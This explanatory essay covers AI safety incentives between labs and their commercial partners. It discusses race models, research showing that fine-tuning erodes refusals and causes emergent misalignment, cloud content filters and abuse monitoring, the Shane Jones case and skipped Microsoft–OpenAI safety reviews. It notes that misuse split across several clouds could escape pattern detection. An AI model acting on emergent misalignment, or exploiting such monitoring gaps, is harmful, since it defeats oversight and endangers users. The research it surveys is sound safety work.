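In Tsoy's model, the provider also invests more in safety when firms pay a flat subscription than when they pay for each unit of text. Charging by use raises the firms' costs and makes them use the provider's model less, so the provider earns less from making it safer. Most of Anthropic's customers pay by use, so by this argument Anthropic has a weaker incentive to invest in safety than it would with a flat fee.

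### What rivals add

A rival raises the cost of delay. If a competitor's launch doubled that cost for both companies in the invented example, the lab would still wait 3.2 weeks, but the partner would release the model at once, leaving the full expected harm of 100. A partner can also face a rival that matters little to the lab, as Microsoft did when it competed with Google in search.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

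Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that is 1 or more. When μ and enmity (e) are both 1, two teams each choose 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is still 1, two teams take full precautions, and the risk with five drops to 60%. A higher μ also reduces the risk, because skipping precautions then gives a team little advantage.

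Knowing more about the other teams can raise the risk of disaster. If every team can see everyone's capability, the leader cuts its precautions when the second team is close behind. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, this knowledge raises the risk from zero to about 42%. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

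By this logic, a partnership can make a race safer by removing one competing team, if the large company would otherwise have built its own AI. Microsoft has undone some of that benefit by developing its own models. However, the race model exaggerates the pressure on companies that sell chatbots, since the second company to release a good one can still make plenty of money.

Newer work models the race over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed. It also summarises a study by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms share the risk of a disaster and can keep racing forever only when that risk is low.

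In that study, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm's progress stays hidden for some time. This secrecy makes it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, because each needs to know whether the other is keeping their agreement to slow down. The result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but they model a one-off race with no such agreement.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people, matched in pairs, repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Its main finding is that players took the unsafe option because they were falling behind. The players had no lawyers or customers, and no reputation to protect, so the result is only suggestive about companies. But it fits the idea that a partner with a weak product may be in more of a hurry to release than the lab that supplies it.

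### When the partner has more to lose

In the invented example, the two companies paid for equal shares of the harm, so the partner wanted to release sooner because delay cost it more. If the partner instead pays for 70% of the harm and the lab for 10%, the partner wants to wait 2.5 weeks and the lab only 1.8, even though a delay still costs the partner five times as much.

A large partner could easily bear more of the damage from a bad release than the lab. Its name is on the product, so customers are likely to blame it first, and a scandal could hurt its other businesses. Microsoft, for example, sells governments and banks software unrelated to OpenAI, and some of them might reconsider if a Microsoft chatbot caused serious harm. But a famous brand also brings in customers quickly, so each week of delay costs more in lost revenue.

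Tsoy assumes that only the customer-facing firms pay for accidents, since the provider doesn't fully control how they use its model. Competition then generally pushes these firms to do more safety work than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants lower costs than its competitors. The provider may do too little, because it shares the gains with the firms it sells to. An extension that makes the provider liable gives similar results.

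This is the clearest theoretical support for a cautious partner, but it covers ordinary errors such as bad advice and offensive answers, not catastrophes. Tsoy also assumes that AI won't let one firm drive the others out of business. A partner that hopes to take over a market with a new product has a much stronger reason to hurry.

The law can change how much of the harm each company pays for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's economic analysis of accidents, in which liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. If several parties can each reduce it, any party that faces no liability will do too little. A contract can make the partner pay damages that the lab would otherwise owe, but it doesn't compensate the person who was hurt. Such a contract could make the partner more careful and the lab less careful, while outsiders face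 the same risk.

A rich company also faces a more credible threat of damages. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies will need enough capital to absorb the cost when an AI agent fails. Claimants gain little by winning against a lab that can't pay, so they may prefer to sue the partner. It's less clear that juries treat rich companies more harshly. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites research by Hans that found no support for a simple "deep pockets" explanation of how people judge corporate liability.

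Greater liability for the company closest to the user doesn't always produce more caution. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models an AI firm and a doctor who can be liable for relying on its tool. The doctor may use the tool too much when liability is low, too little when it is moderate, and too much again when it is high, because the firm changes the tool's design in response. The doctor roughly resembles a partner that releases a lab's model, so greater liability for the partner might change the model it receives as well as how long it waits to release it.

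A partner that wants to release early has more reason to wait if it expects to deal with the lab again. In the original example, a partner that had agreed to wait 2.4 weeks could save about 2 by releasing the model after 1.4 weeks. If the lab could respond with worse terms for the next model, and those terms would cost the partner more than 2, the partner would do better to keep its promise. The threat only works if the lab finds out about the early release and is able to impose the worse terms. A lab that gets all its computing power from one partner may not be able to, and a partner that expects to replace the lab's models with its own has less to lose from worse terms.

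## What a partner can change in a model and its safeguards

A partner can keep to the lab's release date and still release something different from what the lab tested. It chooses a version of the model, may train it further, writes the system prompt, connects search and other tools, sets the content filters, and decides what to log and when to install updates. Some of these choices can weaken the lab's safety training even if nobody intends them to.

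Suppose a partner wants to build a health assistant. The lab has trained its model to ask users which pills they have already taken before it answers a question about taking more.

An early version of the model may lack some of that training, which is why the training behind Bing Chat became an issue between Microsoft and OpenAI. A lab can also offer two versions of a finished model. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Microsoft sells both through its cloud catalogue, but it states that Anthropic alone decides who may use Mythos, the less restricted version.

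### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The partner might train its health assistant on good answers to common questions about medicines. These examples are harmless, but nearly all of them show an assistant doing what the user asked. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make such answers more likely, and nothing in the examples rewards the model for keeping the refusals it learned earlier.

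In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can damage a model's safety by accident. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat both became less safe after the researchers trained them on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety declined more for some kinds of harm than others, and the researchers suspected that its original safety training had covered some kinds better.

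Later models have the same weakness. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested versions of Llama 3, including two with additional safety training that at first complied with none of the harmful test requests. After training on 100 ordinary examples from the Alpaca dataset, those two complied with 85.7% and 59.6% of the requests, and the standard version of Llama 3 complied with 75.4%. It found the same trend with the Dolly dataset and with another family of models, Qwen2.5.

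The same 100 examples did much less damage to two of the models' other learned abilities, one of which was answering science questions. A partner that checks only whether its assistant still does its job well could therefore miss the loss of safety. The researchers deliberately sent harmful requests, which most customers of a health assistant would never do, so the percentages don't predict how often accidents would happen.

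Further training can make a model less safe even when the subject is harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B became less safe after training on school maths problems, on sorting sentences by sentiment, and on code. The damage was worse when the training data also contained some harmful examples.

Screening the training data helps catch harmful examples, but not harmless ones that can also weaken the model's safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that toxicity filters don't flag harmless examples, so the partner gets no warning. The paper instead tries to score each training example by how much it weakens the model's safety.

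Medical models are the closest comparison to the invented health assistant. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant safety benefit overall from the medical training. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe, UltraMedical consistently improved, and the effect on MedGemma depended on model size. So fine-tuning a model for medicine can make it safer, but the company has to aim for that and test the result.

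Testing a model is harder when a company doesn't know how someone else trained it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 published adaptations of four small open models and used an AI model to check whether their descriptions covered the task, training method, data and safety. A company that wants to use one of these adaptations may have to decide whether to release, block or repair it without this information. The paper proposes a repair that needs no further training. The researchers tested 14 models, chosen partly because some were deliberately unsafe, so the sample can't show how often published adaptations lose safety.

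*Unforgotten Safety* tries to prevent the damage during training. It treats the lost safety as a kind of forgetting and borrows methods from continual learning, a field that studies how a model can learn a new task without losing an old one. These methods are useful only if the partner knows that the model has safety training to protect, and it may not know this if the lab's handover notes describe only the model's abilities.

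### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad examples in one narrow field misbehaves on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this failure from weakened refusal, in which the model merely complies with harmful requests it used to turn down.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by training a model to write code with security flaws. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions. The lower figure probably better reflects how common the behaviour was. When the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared.

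One explanation is that the model infers from its training examples what kind of author wrote them. Skilfully written but insecure code suggests an author who means harm, and the model starts to write like that author on every subject, whereas code written for a security course suggests a teacher. A rival explanation is that the broad misbehaviour is a by-product of training, which changes whatever parts of the model help with the narrow task, including some that also affect unrelated answers.

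*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested both ideas on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researchers identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that seemed to carry the misbehaviour. When they suppressed it throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they instead removed the pattern from the changes training made to the model's parameters, 26.6% of answers were still misaligned. This counts against the by-product explanation, although the researchers studied only one model.

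A partner could run into this problem without bad intent. A bank might train an assistant on advice its staff gave to clients, without realising how reckless some of it was. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a similar case, in which researchers deliberately trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The model's rate of misaligned answers on other subjects rose from zero to 40.7%, and its score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

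They then tried to repair the model by steering its internal activity towards honesty as it answered. Their two methods raised the honesty score well above its starting level, to 79.4% and 74.6%, but the model still gave misaligned answers 24.2% and 20.8% of the time. A partner that tested only honesty would have concluded that the repair had fully worked.

These rates aren't comparable between studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work showing that the measured rate shifts substantially when a different judge, usually another AI model, scores the same answers. A single rate can also fail to distinguish a misaligned model from one that training has made worse at everything. The paper therefore measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, along with refusal, coherence and ability, and compares each model trained on harmful data with one trained on matching harmless data.

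Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour varies from one test question to another. A short test could therefore miss it altogether. They also found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This might eventually help partners choose better test questions.

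Nearly all of these experiments used models that anyone can download and train, so they are weaker evidence about a model that a partner fine-tunes through a service with safety checks, such as the one Microsoft runs on Azure. But they confirm that an adapted model needs new tests, even if the training data was harmless. A company that retrains a model may also take on legal duties.

### Instructions, search and tools

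A new system prompt doesn't remove a model's safety training, but it can include instructions that work against that training. For example, a partner might tell its health assistant to be brief and avoid follow-up questions. This is a reasonable request from a designer who has watched users give up on long conversations, but it also discourages the model from asking which pills a user has taken, even when a safe answer depends on knowing.

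Search gives the model text that the lab has never tested it on. The assistant may recommend a wrong dose because it found that dose on a web forum, even though its training hasn't changed. If it can also order a repeat prescription, it can act on the mistake.

The available tools may depend on where the model runs. Anthropic offers only a basic version of web search, and no code execution, for Claude models hosted on Azure's machines. Customers of the same Microsoft service who choose Anthropic's machines can use both in full. A partner could build a replacement for a missing tool, but it would then have to do its own testing of the model with that tool.

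Anthropic leaves some safeguards to the companies that build products with its models. It advises them to warn or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules, and sometimes to limit users to a fixed set of prompts. It also offers free additional filters, but the companies have to enable them.

### Filters

A content filter runs outside the model, so it still works after fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals. The filter in Microsoft's Foundry cloud service, which includes OpenAI's models, checks for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and rates each at four severity levels. It could miss an answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug, because that may not fit any of these categories.

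Azure OpenAI's content filter blocks medium- and high-severity content by default, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*. Customers can also block low-severity content or let medium-severity content through. They need Microsoft's approval to switch the filter off. In December 2025, only "managed customers" could apply for that approval, and no other company could become one at the time.

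Labs also run their own filters, often against rarer and more serious dangers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with added classifiers that at first looked only for help with biological weapons, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic can exempt customers from some of these classifiers after checking that they are legitimate organisations with adequate security. Claude Fable 5 also has additional classifiers, which can refuse requests on Microsoft's cloud as well as on Anthropic's own service.

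### The same model on four services

Anthropic sells Claude directly and through Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which makes Claude a good model to compare across clouds. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that its real-time classifiers and its rules for exemptions were consistent on every platform. It also rewarded people who reported ways around the safeguards, and monitored public forums and black markets, regardless of platform. It monitored stored conversations and responded to new attacks on every platform too, but with "some technical implementation differences".

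Those differences have mattered more since Anthropic introduced special rules for its most capable models. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rules apply on every cloud, and the default is to store all prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Anthropic argues that some misuse, such as state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, is visible only across many requests. But which company stores the conversations, and who may read them, varies by cloud.

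The table shows the arrangements for Claude Fable 5 in the second half of 2026.

| Where a customer buys it | What is stored | Who may read flagged conversations | Exemption from storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own platform | All prompts and answers, for 30 days | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers | Temporary, for eligible companies |
| Microsoft Foundry | All prompts and answers, for 30 days | Anthropic's reviewers | Temporary, for eligible companies |
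| Amazon Bedrock | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, within Amazon's cloud | Amazon's reviewers | Until 31 December 2026, for eligible companies |
| Google Cloud | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Google's employees, and possibly Anthropic's | Not always possible; customers have to ask |

Exempting a customer removes the chance to find a pattern over several weeks, but Anthropic's real-time classifiers stay on and can still block a single dangerous answer.

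The entry for Google is uncertain because Google's and Anthropic's documents differ. In August 2026, Google Cloud told customers they must share their Fable 5 data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. By October, Anthropic was telling customers that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. The rule may have changed in between, as it did at Amazon.

Who could read suspicious conversations on Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, changed twice in about seven months. In April 2026, AWS described its checks on Bedrock as fully automated, with no human review. It might share summary figures from its classifiers with the labs. When Fable 5 arrived in June, customers had to let Amazon send their prompts and answers to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported. By November, AWS's *Data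 retention* described that setting as obsolete. Amazon now keeps the data and does the human review that Anthropic requires, and Anthropic doesn't receive the conversations.

Amazon's customers can still choose a service that Anthropic operates itself. Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Platform on AWS with managed AI agent tools* describes this second service, which is available through an ordinary AWS account and processes data outside Amazon's own systems. Two companies could therefore use the same model through AWS accounts but have different people watching for misuse.

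Cloud partners monitor less capable models less. AWS doesn't store conversations with Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, whatever setting the customer chooses. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, it keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, and keeps it for up to 30 days for automated checks, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. On Azure, Microsoft's reviewers may read conversations with OpenAI's models if Microsoft's systems have flagged them. Google normally logs only suspicious prompts, for up to 90 days, and by default exempts customers who have a master agreement with Google Cloud.

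A partner can easily take over some checks. Anthropic compares images uploaded to its own products with databases of known child sexual abuse material. On Bedrock, Amazon runs its own detection, can block such material, and may report it to the American authorities. Misuse spread slowly across several clouds is harder to catch. If Amazon, Google and Anthropic each see a third of the requests, possibly none of them will see enough to recognise the pattern, even though Anthropic stored the data to find such patterns.

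However, customers have good reasons to keep the lab from seeing their data. InfoQ (2026) quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, forbids the use of Claude through Microsoft because of how Anthropic handles the data. A cloud company that wants the bank's business would prefer a model whose maker never sees the conversations, so a lab that insists on seeing them may lose the sale.

Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. Customers can store the conversations in their own cloud account while automated systems look for signs of serious misuse, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Warnings go straight to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them. This suits a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee, but it would work less well if the people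 receiving the warnings were the ones misusing the model.

Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers on the design, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that these were large buyers that chose to take part.

All of this comes from the companies' descriptions of their own services. Nobody appears to have published a test that sends the same harmful requests to the same model on all four services and compares the answers, so it isn't known whether the differences in monitoring lead to more misuse on one service than another.

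### Updates

A lab may fix a weakness within days, but its partner's customers benefit only when the fix reaches the version they use. Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a new attack. It can do this without changing the model, so the fix can protect older models too.

A fix that requires more training takes longer to reach users. If the partner has fine-tuned a copy of the health assistant's model, it has to fine-tune the lab's improved version too and test the result. Waiting can be sensible because an untested update may break something else, but users are still exposed to the old weakness in the meantime.

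Partners may also keep older models on sale for longer. They set the retirement dates for Claude models on the clouds they operate, and Anthropic warns that these dates can differ from its own. Microsoft Foundry follows Anthropic's schedule, but a customer on another cloud could still be using a model that Anthropic had withdrawn from its own service, perhaps because a newer one was safer.

### Shane Jones and the image generator

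Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, learned how hard it can be to report a fault when one company makes the model and another makes the product. He spent months testing Copilot Designer, a Microsoft image generator that used OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and found that it could add unrequested violent or sexual content to images. According to WHDH, he wrote that some of the images he got for "car accident" included a sexually objectified woman.

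Jones reported the problem to his managers at Microsoft. According to AIWI, which supports whistleblowers, they told him to take it to OpenAI because the model was OpenAI's. He did so through the channel they had given him and received no response. In December 2023, he posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials* reports that a manager then told him Microsoft's legal team demanded he delete the letter, and that he reluctantly did. In January 2024, OpenAI told reporters that it had investigated his report and that the technique he described didn't bypass its safety systems.

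Jones then met Senate staff in February and took his concerns to the attorney general of Washington state, where Microsoft has its headquarters. On 6 March he wrote to the FTC and to Microsoft's board. Fortune (2024) reports that the FTC confirmed receiving his letter but declined to comment further.

A Microsoft engineer had repeatedly asked the company to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards, and Microsoft refused, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*. He then asked instead for warnings in the product and an age rating for mature audiences. He also wanted the board to commission an independent investigation into whether Microsoft was selling unsafe products without disclosing known risks, Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2024) reports. Two days after his letters, CNBC reported that Microsoft had begun to block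 some of the prompts that produced disturbing images.

Most of what is known about the exchanges inside Microsoft comes from Jones. He believed the "core issue" was in DALL-E 3, so Microsoft had some reason to send him to OpenAI. But he also said that people who made images through ChatGPT didn't get the same harmful results, because OpenAI used different safeguards there.

If Jones was right, OpenAI could consider the problem largely solved in ChatGPT, while Microsoft could attribute the fault in Copilot Designer to OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Microsoft could have added safeguards similar to ChatGPT's without waiting for OpenAI to change the model. Jones needed one of the companies to take responsibility for his report, whichever of them had to fix the problem.

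## The joint Microsoft–OpenAI safety review and the releases that missed it

When Jones was looking for someone to deal with DALL-E 3, Microsoft and OpenAI already had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review their most capable models before release. But Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on the public without the board's approval, and Musk's lawyers accuse OpenAI of releasing a later model without a review.

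### How the review was supposed to work

Microsoft (2023) described the board in a statement to the British government that October, just before a summit on AI safety. The two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, before any regulation required them. They agreed on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model has to go to the board. The board had to review such a model before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which presumably means its use in another product. A model could therefore go to the board once before OpenAI released it and again before Microsoft added it to Bing.

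For each review, staff at the two companies documented how they had mapped, measured and managed the model's risks. For a search chatbot, mapping might mean finding that it sometimes insults people, measuring would mean counting how often, and managing might mean adding a filter and then counting again. The documents covered adversarial testing and third-party evaluations "as appropriate", so the board could apparently approve a model that no outsider had tested.

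The board's work included finding out what a model could do. This makes the thresholds awkward to apply, because somebody has to estimate a model's abilities first to decide whether it needs a review. The estimate is easy for a model as new as GPT-4 was in 2022. It's harder for a cheaper or slightly improved version of a model the board has already approved, and a team in a hurry has a reason to conclude that it doesn't need a review.

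Microsoft also ran its own later review of the model inside a finished product. At that stage it could add safeguards such as filters and measure their effect. This review could find faults in Bing that would never show up in tests of the model alone. But it couldn't replace the joint review, because the only company taking part was the one that wanted to release the product.

Microsoft's description leaves out who sat on the joint board and who could block a release. If both companies had to agree, OpenAI could keep a model out of Bing, and Microsoft could hold up an OpenAI launch. If the board only gave advice, either company could ignore it. The thresholds aren't public, and it's unclear whether the board still operates. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it expected the process to evolve. Microsoft has no say in OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee.

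By October 2023, the companies had reviewed several frontier models in this way, including GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, said that the company's safety protocols, including the joint board, rarely seemed to slow anything down, according to a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald. A board that rarely delays releases may be too lenient, or the companies may prepare their models well because they expect a review. The board reportedly approved only one of three new features for GPT-4, which is some evidence that it did withhold approval.

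### GPT-4 in India

In late 2022, months before OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft tested it on Bing users in India. The users didn't know they were using GPT-4, and the joint Microsoft–OpenAI board hadn't approved the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* attributes this account to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

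A limited release is a normal way to find a product's faults. People who know they are testing something can treat its answers with suspicion and report the bad ones, but Bing's users in India had less reason to do either. As members of the public, they were using a product that had, for them, already been released.

The version used in the test probably had less safety training than the one OpenAI launched in March 2023, because OpenAI was still working on the model in late 2022. The size of the difference isn't public. Microsoft may have added its own safeguards or carried out its own product review before the test, so the missing approval doesn't prove that it skipped every other precaution.

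Kokotajlo had made the central claim two years earlier in the New York Times article, where he said that some OpenAI employees believed the version of Bing on trial in India contained the unreleased GPT-4. He was repeating what colleagues had told him, and Microsoft denied the claim. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called this his only specific complaint in the article and warned that readers hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed.

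Microsoft then changed its account. In 2024 its spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that GPT-4 wasn't involved in the Indian tests. Madhyamam, a regional news site, reports that after the New Yorker investigation appeared, the company confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. If the report is accurate, it would settle which model Microsoft used, because a company has little reason to make such an admission falsely. But the confirmation rests on that one report, and a court exhibit or a published statement from Microsoft would be firmer evidence.

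Former employees also had a financial reason to keep quiet. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time of the test, wrote in May 2024 that he had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left, solely to avoid losing equity he had already earned. A second clause stopped him from revealing that the agreement existed. Fortune (2024) reports that Kokotajlo gave up his equity to speak freely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's equity, but that the term allowing it to do so should never have been in its documents. Because agreements like these were in force, the lack of public complaints before 2024 is weak evidence that employees were not worried.

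### Who at OpenAI knew

OpenAI reportedly advised Microsoft against the test, but Microsoft went ahead. Madhyamam also writes that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's safety staff gave the advice and never learned that Microsoft had gone ahead, or if "leadership" means the directors.

The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI was separate from the joint safety board. One of its directors, Tasha McCauley, was leaving a meeting when an employee pulled her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it, according to a New Yorker passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Hilton recalled that the missed review "just was kind of completely ignored".

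The date of McCauley's conversation is uncertain. The conversation may have followed the meeting in the winter of 2022 where Altman told the directors about approvals for GPT-4. If it did, at least one director knew about the test before Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023.

Whether Altman concealed anything depends on what he knew. If OpenAI's staff had told him about the test, he left out a serious fact about the company's most important partner. If they hadn't, the mistake was theirs, and OpenAI had no reliable way to get such news to its chief executive. The New Yorker's wording, that he "neglected to mention" the test, suggests that he knew. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations about Altman, though it's unclear whether the denial covered the India test. In her book *The Optimist*, Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey connects the test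 with the directors' decision to dismiss Altman in November 2023, according to Business Today (2025).

### Sydney's earlier tests and the complaint of November 2022

Microsoft had been testing a chatbot in India long before GPT-4 existed. Sydney was its internal name for the product, and a product can keep its name while the company replaces the model inside it. The evidence covers three overlapping tests or moments:

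| When | What people in India used | Which model | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| From late 2020 | A chat feature | "Earlier models" | A statement by Microsoft |
| November 2022 | The chatbot Sydney | Unknown | A user's complaint |
| Late 2022 | A new version of Bing | GPT-4 | Kokotajlo, The New Yorker and Microsoft's reported confirmation |

In 2023, after Sydney's conversation with a New York Times columnist had become front-page news, Microsoft told Semafor that it "began testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India in late 2020". It added that what it learned had helped its work on the new Bing. The statement describes only the models used when testing began, so it doesn't rule out a switch to GPT-4 two years later. But a quick reader could conclude that all of Microsoft's testing in India had used older technology.

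Confusion between the two programmes may also explain the 2024 denial. A spokesman who asked colleagues about "the India tests" could have been told about the older chat feature and repeated the answer in good faith, or he could have known the denial was false. No public evidence shows which happened, but a partner that loses track of which model it gave to which users has a safety problem even if nobody lied.

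The November 2022 complaint dates from the same period as the unapproved GPT-4 test, but it may not be about GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seem to have seen Sydney's disturbing behaviour months before the American press noticed it. Some of them may still have been using the older models, and a chatbot can behave badly with those or with GPT-4. Linking the complaint to the test would require Microsoft's records of which users had which model.

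Whichever model was responsible, a member of the public had described a problem with Sydney about three months before the wider release. If the model was GPT-4, Microsoft had an early warning about the technology it was going to launch. If it was an older model, Microsoft could reasonably have expected a newer one to behave better, but it would have had to test that.

### Three features and one approval

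In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the board had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from Hagey's book.

The joint board seems to have worked in this case. It judged the features separately and didn't approve all of them. It may have rejected the other two, or it may not have finished reviewing them. The account doesn't prove that OpenAI released those two without permission. If Toner is right, the problem was that the directors got a false report of the review's result, and one of them found out only later.

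Altman might have misremembered, or counted approvals that he expected to receive. Toner's other criticisms make a one-off mistake less likely. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, reported that Toner said in 2024 that Altman didn't tell the directors in advance about ChatGPT's launch and gave them misleading information. But Toner is also the source of the story about the three features, and she had helped to dismiss Altman, so her other claims don't independently confirm it.

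Testimony from a second director, McCauley, supports the general complaint about Altman's candour but doesn't establish what he said about the three features. In a video deposition that the jury saw in May 2026, she said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also described resistance to oversight and repeated crises. She gave this evidence under oath, whereas the story of the three features comes from a journalist's account based on insiders. McCauley had also voted to dismiss Altman.

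### GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI is the company accused in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 from late 2023. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contends that Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. If that is true, OpenAI avoided a review that it had helped to design, and its conduct doesn't fit the account of a careful lab with a reckless partner.

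Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert on how nonprofits should be run, to assume that the claim was correct. Schizer answered that a nonprofit's directors can't accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, which he said was his usual consulting rate. He was an expert witness with no knowledge of the release itself, so his answer helps show how serious a skipped review would be but isn't evidence that OpenAI skipped one.

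Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, is a much better source on the facts. In a sworn video deposition, she said that Altman had once falsely claimed that lawyers had cleared a model to bypass an internal safety board, Particle News reports. This closely resembles Molo's claim, and the model may well have been GPT-4 Turbo, but the news summary doesn't name it. Murati worked directly with Altman and could have checked with the lawyers. She also left in 2024 to build a competing company, so she isn't a neutral witness.

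Altman testified a few days later. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he rejected Musk's central claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity" and argued that OpenAI needed a for-profit structure to raise enough money. He was defending the partnership as a whole, which leaves the question about the review unresolved.

GPT-4 Turbo may not have needed a review under the companies' own rules. The joint board had already examined GPT-4, and OpenAI could argue that a cheaper version didn't cross a new capability threshold. If that was right, a lawyer might properly have said that no review was necessary. But according to Murati, Altman misreported what the lawyers had said. If staff could skip the board whenever someone told them that the lawyers agreed, they needed the lawyers' answer in writing.

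### Whether a missed review matters if the model is harmless

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, accepted in her testimony that the model released in India hadn't posed a great risk. But she was concerned about the precedent, because a company that can bypass a review for a weak model can do the same for a dangerous one.

OpenAI and Microsoft can reasonably argue that the procedure they broke mattered little in this case. GPT-4 in a search engine could insult people or give them false information, but it couldn't do the kind of damage that safety researchers fear most from later systems. No serious injury from the Indian test has come to light. Reviews also take experts' time, and it makes sense to spend more of it on more dangerous models.

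People judged the model harmless with the benefit of hindsight. Suppose a company skips the review whenever it believes a model is safe, and it's right 19 times out of 20. Each of those times, skipping the review saves weeks and nothing bad happens, so the company grows more confident in its judgement. The company then releases the twentieth model, which is unsafe, without the review that could have caught the problem. A good record without reviews is therefore poor evidence that the next model is safe to release without one.

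Schizer reasons the same way about GPT-4 Turbo. He considers safety a core part of OpenAI's mission, so he thinks the directors have to care whether managers follow the process as well as how each release turns out. A nonprofit's directors need managers to report accurately which reviews took place, even if, as defenders of the companies could fairly argue, their job is to oversee the managers and not to supervise individual launches.

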